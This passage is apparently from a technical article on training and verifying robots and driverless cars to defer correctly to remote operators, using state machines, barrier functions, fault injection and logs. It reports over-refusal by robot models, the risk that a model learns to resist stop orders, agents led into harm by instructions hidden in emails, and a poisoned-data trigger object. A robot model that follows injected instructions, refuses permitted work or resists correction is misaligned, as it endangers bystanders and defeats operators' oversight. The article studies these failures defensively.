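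The network also predicted experts' decisions poorly. In ten further simulated episodes, experts switched control seven times. The network predicted six switches, two of them correctly. In the real trials, supervisors made 4 of the 22 switches by hand, so the program was not solely responsible for the 90 percent success rate in those trials.

Zhang and colleagues found that latency, jitter and packet loss rose clearly before experts handed control to the robot, but none of the visual scores changed by a statistically significant amount before experts took control back. TEAR therefore has much better evidence for learning when the link is failing than for learning when the robot is failing.

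TEAR chooses between controllers and doesn't evaluate individual commands. It can't refuse a command, so nothing in the design specifically prevents an operator with a good connection from steering the arm into the table. The team didn't test forged commands, which would look like those of an operator with an excellent connection if they arrived promptly.

### Learning from interventions

TEAR's experts showed the program when to switch. A person can also teach the onboard model itself by stepping in when it makes a mistake. A typical procedure has four steps:

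1. The robot does the task by itself while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when something goes wrong, and the system records the sensor readings and the person's actions.
3. Engineers add these recordings to the training data and retrain the model.
4. The robot tries again, makes different mistakes, and the person corrects those.

This builds on DAgger, a 2011 method that collects an expert's actions in the situations the robot gets into. Perfect demonstrations leave out most of these situations, such as being halfway onto a kerb, because the expert doesn't make the mistakes that lead to them. A later version, ThriftyDAgger, lets the robot request help when a situation is new or risky, within a limit on the person's time.

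Interventions are good evidence about how to recover from an error but much weaker evidence about when to defer, because the person prevails in every recorded disagreement. The remote agent's "No" in Austin would look like a successful intervention, since the car had stopped, received an answer and driven on without a crash. A model trained on that record would learn to do the same. Engineers therefore need to label each intervention as right or wrong, using later evidence such as video from the bus.

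When the person doesn't intervene, that can also be misleading, because the robot may have been doing well or the person may have been looking at another screen.

### Late and missing commands

Engineers can simulate any number of delays from ordinary recordings, which is easier than collecting real ones. They replace a recorded command with one from half a second, two seconds or ten seconds earlier, and give the model the older command's true age. They label the example with the action that was right at the later moment. They also delete some commands and label those stretches with the planned action for a lost link.

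Many of the delayed commands in the training set should still be correct. If they are all wrong, the model can learn to reject any old command, including one that gives a still-valid destination. With a mix of correct and incorrect delayed commands, the model has to check whether the scene has changed. Peng and colleagues trained their cloud model on a similar mix of current and outdated images.

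Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial delays leave out congestion and cases where the video and the commands degrade together. In a common version of that problem, the video freezes while the command channel keeps working. The operator's orders then arrive in 50 milliseconds but are based on the street as it was a minute ago, and a program that measures only the command channel doesn't detect the fault.

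### Wrong and impossible orders

Robot models usually learn from recordings in which someone gives an instruction and the robot carries it out. Some teams also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The resulting training data contains no examples of a robot staying still because an instruction was bad.

Telling the model to be careful doesn't reliably fix this. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight robot models on 1,413 faulty instructions, which contradicted themselves, named a missing object, assumed a false position or asked for something physically impossible. The model π0.5 completed the original task 94.5 percent of the time with valid instructions and still did so 77 percent of the time with faulty ones. OpenVLA dropped from 79 to 22.5 percent, but its arm usually still headed for the original object and failed along the way, so the drop didn't come from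 refusals.

Hou and colleagues then added a prompt to check the instruction first and hold back if it was faulty. The prompt lowered the completion rates of OpenVLA and π0-FAST more on valid instructions, which they should have carried out, than on faulty ones. OpenVLA's rate fell by 20 points on valid instructions and 5 on faulty ones, while π0-FAST's fell by 39 and 21.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* tried retraining instead, replacing 15 percent of the instructions in the training data with blanks, vague sentences or random letters and labelling those examples "hold still". In 1,800 later episodes with such inputs, the retrained robots never completed a task, whereas a robot trained without these examples did so about 60 percent of the time. But the retrained robots had only learned to recognise inputs that weren't instructions, and couldn't tell whether an instruction made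 sense. When it named an object that wasn't there, they still completed some other task in 66 to 70 percent of episodes.

The same study tested a check that needs no retraining. It compares the movement the model proposes for the instruction with the one it proposes for a blank instruction, and holds the robot still if the two are nearly identical. The check worked on five of six models, wrongly blocking at most 5 percent of valid instructions. On the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22 percent of valid instructions and let through a third of the nonsense ones.

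A model that learns to reject one kind of error may not reject another. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model learned to reject false questions about valid images, but its error rate at declining valid questions about unusable images rose from 45 to 74 percent. Training aimed at unusable images cut that rate to 6 percent. A car that has learned to question a mistaken agent may therefore still rely on images from a blinded camera.

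### Stopping partway through

A model can also learn to refuse a task at the start but fail to stop partway through. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an unmodified model begin a forbidden task in simulation, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they had control from the start, but did so in nearly every episode when they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but made the robot drop the bottle it was holding.

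The team took recordings of the forbidden task, replaced every arm movement with "stay where you are", and left the gripper as it was. They then trained the model on these recordings together with unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. When the retrained model took over partway through the forbidden task, it finished the task in 1.3 percent of episodes, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model, and it dropped nothing.

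Liu and colleagues first check that holding still is a safe response to the task. This check matters because hovering in place was the dangerous choice for the Stalker drone whose wiring overheated.

Most of these models learned one fixed prohibition, so they didn't have to judge whether to follow an order. But in one test the right response depended on the scene. An attacker had tampered with the training data so that seeing a certain object made the model take an action the attacker had chosen. The retraining cut the attack's success rate from 87.5 percent to zero, even though the same instruction could appear in both normal and attacked examples. A car needs something closer to this, because whether it should obey "proceed" depends on the street.

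### The same words from different senders

The command "drive on" is evidence that the road is clear when it comes from a verified remote agent, but not when the robot's camera reads it on a cardboard sign. Developers of language models already train them to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and both above text in a web page or email. A robot's training set could similarly repeat each command word for word with different senders and different correct responses. The label identifying the sender has to come from the code that checks signatures, because anyone can write "this is the control room" in a message.

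Current models seem to need this training. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, describes a set of 36 tasks called ArmedAgent, in which AI agents control a robot arm. Some of the users are malicious, some don't realise the danger, and some instructions are hidden in emails and similar material. Researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on a real arm in five tasks, once each, and it produced the harmful outcome in all five.

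A passer-by's "stop" should count for more than an operator's "go", so a single ranking of senders is not enough. The training examples need to vary the sender and the type of command together. They also need to include cases in which the highest-ranked sender is wrong, or the model may learn to obey that sender even when its own sensors contradict the command.

Rules from the manufacturer should normally outrank a user's request too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can apply such rules. One rule allows the robot to lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and a user asks the model to point to the items in a picture that the robot can handle. The models broke the rules in 39 to 75 percent of cases. The users in this test want the robot to stay within its limits, so the results don't show whether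 a model would put the rules above a user's wishes.

The team retrained one model with only 200 pictures and rules. The model learned to list every object, mark each as allowed or not, and then answer. A further round of training penalised it for pointing at a forbidden object. It then had the lowest violation rate of any model tested. Its general accuracy at pointing didn't change significantly, which is reassuring because a model could also avoid violations by pointing at nothing.

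### Judging physical danger

This test is part of ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and also used AI to write and amend lists of safety rules for robots. The second version has 164 pictures with rules, 319 written scenarios based on American hospital injury reports, and 287 generated videos. Five people judged each scenario and video.

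In September 2025, the leading models named the likely injury in a written scenario 92 percent of the time. They were worse at judging whether a given action would make that injury more or less likely; the best model was right 74 percent of the time. Two smaller versions of GPT-5 scored 5 and 20 percent lower than the full model on naming the injury, which matters because an onboard computer may only have room for a small model.

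Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which an injury in a video could be prevented, with an average error of 0.75 seconds. That may be accurate enough to warn someone about a pan on a stove, but a car at 35 mph travels nearly 12 metres in that time.

These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside the robot models described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses tasks that break its rules, triggers a protective stop when someone comes too close, blocks tasks that the robot probably can't do, and asks a person when an instruction is unclear. This comes close to the five responses in the earlier table, although the description doesn't mention old or forged commands.

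*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this type of feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot still needs a separate stop that works when the model misses someone.

A model can also recognise a danger and fail to act on it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an AI agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then made plans that ignored them. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests for this gap by giving twelve models hazardous household instructions to carry out and separately asking them whether the same instructions are risky.

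Models may be more likely to refuse when the wording of a request makes the harm obvious. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three other recent models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Astra's five harmful outcomes in ArmedAgent suggest that it does worse on other tasks, perhaps because an email or an unsuspecting user gives less warning of harm. A remote agent's mistaken "No" gives even less warning, since it looks exactly like a correct one.

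### Training the wrong habit

Suppose a fleet logs 100,000 remote commands. The onboard model disagrees with 100 of them, and the operator is wrong in 20 of those cases. A model that always obeys is then right 99.98 percent of the time. Learning to compare the command with the camera image would improve its accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, so ordinary training barely rewards that skill.

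*LangForce* (2026) found the same problem in reverse. It trained a robot model on images alone, and the model succeeded at 44.6 percent of its tasks, compared with 47.8 percent with instructions. The scenes in training and testing were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the image. When two inputs nearly always agree, a model can learn from one and ignore the other.

Adding many examples of refusal creates the opposite problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains why language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. The models learn to associate harmless words and phrases in the harmful requests with refusal, then refuse other requests that contain them. Similarly, if every school bus in a car's training data appears with a refusal, the car may learn to refuse whenever it sees one, and wait even behind a bus parked outside a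 garage. *VLN-NF* (2026) reports a related fault in robots that search for objects. A robot allowed to answer "not found" could do so before it had searched properly.

Liu and colleagues produced both extremes by leaving out half of their training data. The ranges cover two sets of simulated tasks.

| Training examples | Finished the forbidden task | Finished permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks only | 99.7–100% | 97–98% |
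| Holding still only | 0–0.3% | 0% |
| Both | 0.3–3.4% | 93–97% |

A benchmark that contains only bad orders can hide over-refusal. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave AI planners 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. The best planner held back on 39 percent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 16.5 percent. In a smaller sample, a prompt that explicitly allowed holding back and included a few examples raised the Gemini planner's rate from 18 to 94 percent. But a planner that never did anything would score 100 percent on this test, and Hou and colleagues' results with valid instructions are a good reason to check how such a prompt affects ordinary work.

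Yeke and colleagues also found that a GPT-5.4 model held back less often when it reasoned for longer, whereas more reasoning generally helped the models that Jindal and colleagues tested. This may be because Jindal's team gave the models a rule to satisfy. Without one, a model can use the extra reasoning to find a way round the problem, such as squeezing an object to make up for a missing sensor.

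The most dangerous form of over-refusal is resisting correction. If a training set contains hundreds of examples in which the operator is mistaken and the right response is always to refuse, the model may learn that operators are generally unreliable and discount an order to stop. Stop orders should therefore appear throughout the training data with the label "comply", even when the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

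### A training set for the school bus

For most of the school bus problem, engineers can label each example by whether the bus's signals were on, rather than with "obey" or "refuse". The bus's own cameras can often establish this. The model learns to estimate the probability that the signals are on from its own camera, the agent's answer, the age of that answer and who sent it. A short written rule then uses the estimate to choose the response, so the training rewards neither obedience nor refusal.

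Suppose the rule is to pass only if the chance of active signals is below 1 percent. This treats a wrong pass as 99 times as bad as a needless wait. In the basic example, a bus has stood still for several minutes, and the onboard model gives a 10 percent chance that its signals are on. A verified agent, who is wrong 5 percent of the time, answers "No" after looking at a current picture. The chance is then:

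0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

The car can pass at walking pace. Each row of the table changes one thing so that the car should instead stay where it is or stop.

| Change to the basic example | Chance of active signals | Correct response | Bad habit it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop arm in clear view | 84% | Refuse, and tell the agent why | Obeying without looking |
| Agent answers "Yes" | 68% | Comply by waiting | Ignoring the agent |
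| Bus has just stopped, and a van hides its side | 11% | Ask again | Treating any "No" as enough |
| Agent's picture is 40 seconds old | 10% | Ask again | Ignoring age |
| Message has no valid signature | 10% | Refuse, and ask the real agent | Trusting the wording |
| Link fails before an answer arrives | 10% | Fail-safe default: stay put | Moving without an answer |
| Agent orders a stop during the pass | Any | Comply by braking | Refusing correction once under way |

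The 84 and 11 percent figures assume that the onboard model's own estimates were 99 and 70 percent. An old or unsigned "No" provides no evidence here, so the estimate stays at 10 percent.

Each of the seven changes should be paired with the basic example, filmed on the same street in the same light, so that the model can't use the street or the weather as a clue. A car that always waits or always passes will get one example in each pair right, so a pair should count as correct only when both answers are right. With 30 streets, the set would have 420 examples, about the scale of the 200 that Jindal and colleagues used for a simpler task. The engineers would mix these examples with ordinary driving data, since Liu and colleagues' robots lost every permitted skill without it.

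Engineers would have to stage many of the wrong answers used in training, because real ones are rare. But if half the answers in the training set are wrong, the model learns that an agent's answer carries no information. A "No" then leaves the 10 percent estimate at 10 percent, and the car never passes a parked bus. To make such a set match a real error rate of 5 percent, engineers should give each wrong answer one-nineteenth of the weight of a right one. To set this weight, the company has to measure how often its agents are wrong about school buses in particular.

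The model could still learn too narrow a rule, such as asking again only when a van blocks the view. The engineers should also hide the bus with lorries, rain and sun glare, and keep one kind of obstruction out of the training data. If the car asks again when it first encounters that obstruction, it has probably learned to respond to a poor view and not just to vans.

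## Verifying that the machine defers correctly

A model that recognizes every school bus in its test set can still fail on a street that nobody filmed, so tests can only estimate how often it fails. Engineers can verify the ordinary code around the model much more thoroughly. The program that chooses which command to carry out can be small enough for a computer to check every situation it could reach, and engineers can derive a limit on braking with a few lines of algebra.

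### A state machine for the delivery robot

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few listed states and changes state only by listed rules. This one decides whether the delivery robot may move:

- **Driving:** the onboard model moves the robot.
- **Waiting:** the robot stands still after asking the operator a question.
- **Lost link:** the robot stands still because no heartbeat has arrived for two seconds.
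- **Stopped:** the robot stands still because somebody ordered it to.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Onboard model can't identify an object ahead | Waiting |
| Waiting | Valid "proceed", and the onboard safety check passes | Driving |
| Driving or waiting | No heartbeat for two seconds | Lost link |
| Lost link | Heartbeat returns | Waiting, with a new question |
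| Any | Stop order | Stopped |
| Stopped | Valid restart order, and the onboard safety check passes | Driving |

An order to proceed or restart is valid if it has a correct signature and hasn't expired. An order to proceed must also answer the robot's latest question. A stop order needs no signature here, because a forged one only delays a parcel. If a stop order coincides with another event, the stop order takes priority. All other events leave the state unchanged. A robot that moves off a tramline before halting would need a fifth state, with limits on how far and how long it can move.

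The program depends on its state, the latest order (none, stop, proceed or restart) and six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the order has expired. That makes at most 4 × 4 × 2⁶ = 1,024 combinations. A tool called a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible event and looks for a violation of properties like these:

- No expired, unsigned or mismatched order ever starts the robot moving.
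- A stop order always leads to the stopped state in the next step.
- The robot leaves the stopped state only after a valid restart order.
- From every state, some sequence of events can get the robot moving again.

Suppose a programmer tests whether an order has expired when it arrives, instead of when the robot starts to move. The checker would report this sequence:

1. The robot is waiting, and a valid "proceed" arrives.
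2. A pedestrian is in the way, so the safety check fails and the program stores the order.
3. The order expires.
4. The pedestrian walks on, the safety check passes, and the robot drives off on an expired order.

A tester who only ever sends orders on an empty pavement would never see this fault.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, applied this kind of check to an underwater vehicle. The vehicle's "Last Response Engine" sits between the human operator and the autopilot and enforces safety. Language models wrote the engine's state machine from a list of requirements, and the model checker FDR then checked it. When a check fails, FDR returns the sequence of events that caused the failure, and another language model uses that sequence to repair the program.

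The engine passed checks for deadlock, in which a program can't continue, and for endless loops of internal steps. These checks are useful, but a program that instantly obeyed every order would also pass them, so the engineers also have to write down what the vehicle must never do.

A proof can't show that the rules are good, either. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. In both modes, it ignores the operator so that nobody can override the protection. Read literally, this means the robot would ignore an order to stop while it is still driving slowly. A checker could prove that the robot follows this rule, but an operator who saw a person in its path still couldn't stop it.

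The state machine in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) is more selective. Even when the drone recognises a person's gesture, it blocks the request if any safety constraint fails. If a monitor detects danger once the drone is moving, the drone enters an emergency hold.

### Runtime assurance

The state machine determines whether the robot may move, while runtime assurance covers how fast it can safely approach an object. In Simplex, the best-known form of runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple backup when necessary.

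For aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, divides the protection into four parts:

- An input manager checks incoming data and compares independent measurements with one another.
- A safety monitor watches for unsafe behaviour.
- A recovery function produces a safe action.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex controller or the recovery function.

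These parts need evidence of rigorous development, but the complex controller doesn't. It could be a neural network, and ASTM also allows it to be a human, so a remote operator's orders can go through the same monitor as the onboard model's. ASTM allows a human to be the recovery function too, but that would be a poor choice for a machine that can lose its link.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage for a robot whose onboard model is updated often, because each update makes some earlier test results out of date.

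### Overriding an order to proceed

A control barrier function, h(x), is a number that engineers calculate from the machine's state x, such as its position and speed. The machine is in the safe set as long as h(x) ≥ 0. The function must account for more than distance. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

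For the delivery robot, h can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/2a

Here d is the distance to the object minus a margin of half a metre, v is the robot's speed and a is its strongest braking. To keep h from falling below zero, the software enforces:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

This is the continuous form of Guler and colleagues' rule for robot arms, which slows the approach as the spare distance shrinks. If the robot's acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the rule becomes:

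u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the operator has ordered the robot to move at 2 metres per second towards the object that might be a bag or a box. The robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and γ is 2 per second. The table shows the highest acceleration that the rule allows if the robot is still moving at full speed.

| Distance to object | h | Highest allowed acceleration | Effect on the order |
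|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.5 m | +3 m/s² | Robot obeys |
| 2.5 m | 1 m | 0 | Robot can hold its speed but not increase it |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² | Robot must brake |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Robot must brake as hard as it can |

With the barrier function, the robot starts braking gently at 2.5 metres and creeps to a halt about half a metre from the object. A Simplex monitor would follow the operator's commands until the robot was 1.5 metres away, then brake fully and stop in the same place.

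Both guarantees depend on the figures in the formula. If the pavement is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the Simplex version is still moving at 1 metre per second when it reaches the object. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from its model. Engineers can assume the weakest braking they expect, but the robot then stops further away and may get stuck more often.

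### What these methods cannot certify

The braking rule stops the robot for a bag as well as for a box, because h depends only on distance and not on what the object is. Verifying that a car stops for a school bus is even harder. Engineers can prove that the car never passes a bus while the car's software records the bus's signals as active, but they can't prove that the record is correct. In Austin, a state machine without errors could still have let the Waymo go, because the agent's "No" was a recent answer from a legitimate sender.

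*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learned driving system with a monitor that detects obstacles from laser scans. For a given distance, the monitor is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a certain height. The paper states that this guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

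If a scanner reports that a box is 4 metres away when it is 2, the robot calculates the wrong h and hits the box while following the rule. An input manager could catch this error by comparing the scanner with a camera, but not if fog or dirt distorts both readings.

A monitor can also be too cautious. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, a car with a basic Simplex design finished its route in only 1 of 10 runs because it braked for an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. A version that also used the learned system's lane detection finished 7 of 10. The researchers proved that adding lane detection doesn't weaken the protection against a missed obstacle, provided that the lane detection is right.

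In another simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to the planner so that it could find a new route before the monitor had to brake. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs. A robot that rejects an operator's order could likewise send back the reason so that the operator can suggest another route.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can test the rest by causing faults on purpose. Bansal and colleagues recorded a simulated car's controls on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle parked in its lane. This also imitates well an order to proceed from an operator who can't see the obstacle. The car crashed in all 10 runs without a monitor and in none with either version of the monitor.

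In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) injected delays while a remote program, rather than a person, steered a simulated car along a lane at 30 km/h. These came on top of existing delays of about 62 milliseconds for video and 10 for commands.

| Added video delay | Added command delay | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
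| 75 ms | 0 | 28 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 0 | 15 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 0 | 11 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 3 of 30 |

When the picture arrived late, the program corrected for a position the car had already left, steered too far and then overcorrected. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of delay, but half the runs had already failed at 150. They note that their figures for steering accuracy cover only completed runs. Leaving out the worst runs can make a bad link look better than it is.

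Real networks also drop data and vary in speed, which this experiment left out. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delay, its variation and packet loss together over a 5G network. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) had people drive a one-tenth-scale vehicle over 4G, partly because its simulated operator had no reaction delay and couldn't adapt as a person would. It left the separate effect of packet loss for future work.

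Neither Khalil and Kwon nor Bansal's team injected a forged message or a wrong answer from a remote agent, and the tests of TEAR, the program that switches control of a robot arm, had no forged commands either. A fuller set of tests for a driverless car could look like this:

| Fault | How to inject it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Late order | Hold a "proceed" for between half a second and a minute | Discard it once it expires |
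| Frozen video | Repeat one frame to the agent while commands still get through | Treat the answer as being as old as the frame |
| Dropout | Cut the link at different points in a manoeuvre | Carry out the planned action, then require a fresh order |
| Wrong answer | Have the agent answer "No" while a bus's signals are on | Refuse or ask again |
| Forged order | Use a wrong key, an old recording or another car's key | Discard it and alert the operator |
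| Stolen account | Send a dangerous order with a valid signature | Keep to the limits that no remote account can change |

The software fault that kept the Stalker drone hovering took effect one second after the autopilot had correctly ordered it home, so the drone would have passed a test that cut the link and checked only that first response. Testers can cut the link at every tenth of a second in a simulator, then repeat the worst cases on a closed track.

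Tests also have to cover what happens around the car. A car that brakes to a standstill every time its link fails does what its designers specified, but Brettin and colleagues found that in simulation this often leads to a rear-end collision.

### How many tests are enough

Ten runs without a crash are much weaker evidence than they seem. If a system fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

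(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

Bansal and colleagues ran each monitor ten times without a crash, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. All ten runs without a monitor crashed, so the monitors clearly help, and the proof adds evidence that the trials can't provide.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. In a simulator, 3,000 ten-second trials take a little over eight hours. On a track, 3,000 five-minute trials take 250 hours, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 25,000 hours.

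Even 3,000 trials are not enough if they are all similar. In Khalil and Kwon's 30 baseline runs, a program that always responds to the same picture in the same way drove six routes five times each. Thirty independent successes would suggest a failure rate below about 10 percent, but these runs were probably not independent. Bansal and colleagues tested only in clear weather and without other traffic.

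Injecting faults lets testers create rare situations as often as they want. If agents are wrong 5 percent of the time, a fleet has to receive about 60,000 answers to get 3,000 wrong ones. A company can test that many much sooner by rerunning the software on recordings of real scenes, with the agent's answer replaced by a wrong one. This shows whether the car would have started to move, but not what would have happened next, because the people in a recording can't react to the car.

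The proofs also reduce the number of trials needed. If a checker has covered every case, engineers don't need to run 3,000 tests of expired orders, but they still need some in case the code on the robot differs from the version they checked.

### Keeping a log of disagreements

Once the cars are in service, their logs can show how often they reject remote advice and who was right. For each answer from an agent, a useful log would contain:

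- the question, the answer and the verified sender
- the age of the picture the agent saw, and the time the answer arrived
- the onboard model's estimate before and after the answer
- what the car did, and which rule decided it
- later evidence of who was right, such as video from the bus

Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 answers about school buses in a year, and 5 percent are wrong:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
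|---|---|---|
| Car followed the answer | 9,310 | 200 |
| Car rejected the answer | 190 | 300 |

The cars rejected 60 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the right ones. Their overall rejection rate of 4.9 percent, or 490 answers, is almost useless by itself, because cars that rejected 490 answers at random would have caught only about 25 wrong ones.

Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the 200 wrong answers that the cars followed, which are the most dangerous entries in the table. The company also needs to review a random sample of the other answers. A sample of 300 would contain about six wrong ones, enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely. The reviewers also need evidence that the agent didn't have, such as video from the bus.

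Aviation has a precedent for this kind of record. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit the ground, and Hobbs and colleagues list recording data about every automatic recovery among the system's main requirements.

American rules for driverless cars require much less data. Under a 2021 order, companies report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. A crash report may show that a remote operator was steering, as Tesla's did. California's utilities commission collects figures on cars that stop and can't continue without help. But neither dataset normally includes a car that correctly rejects a wrong answer about a school bus.

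NHTSA's request to Waymo for its encounters with stopped school buses came closer, but it covered only one company and one type of incident. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and the companies wouldn't say how often their remote workers step in. A regulator could require companies to report the four figures in the table for each type of question, and could keep the figures confidential if necessary.

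The companies should also report the figures separately for each software version, because a yearly average could hide a faulty release like the one that caused Waymo's illegal passes in autumn 2025.
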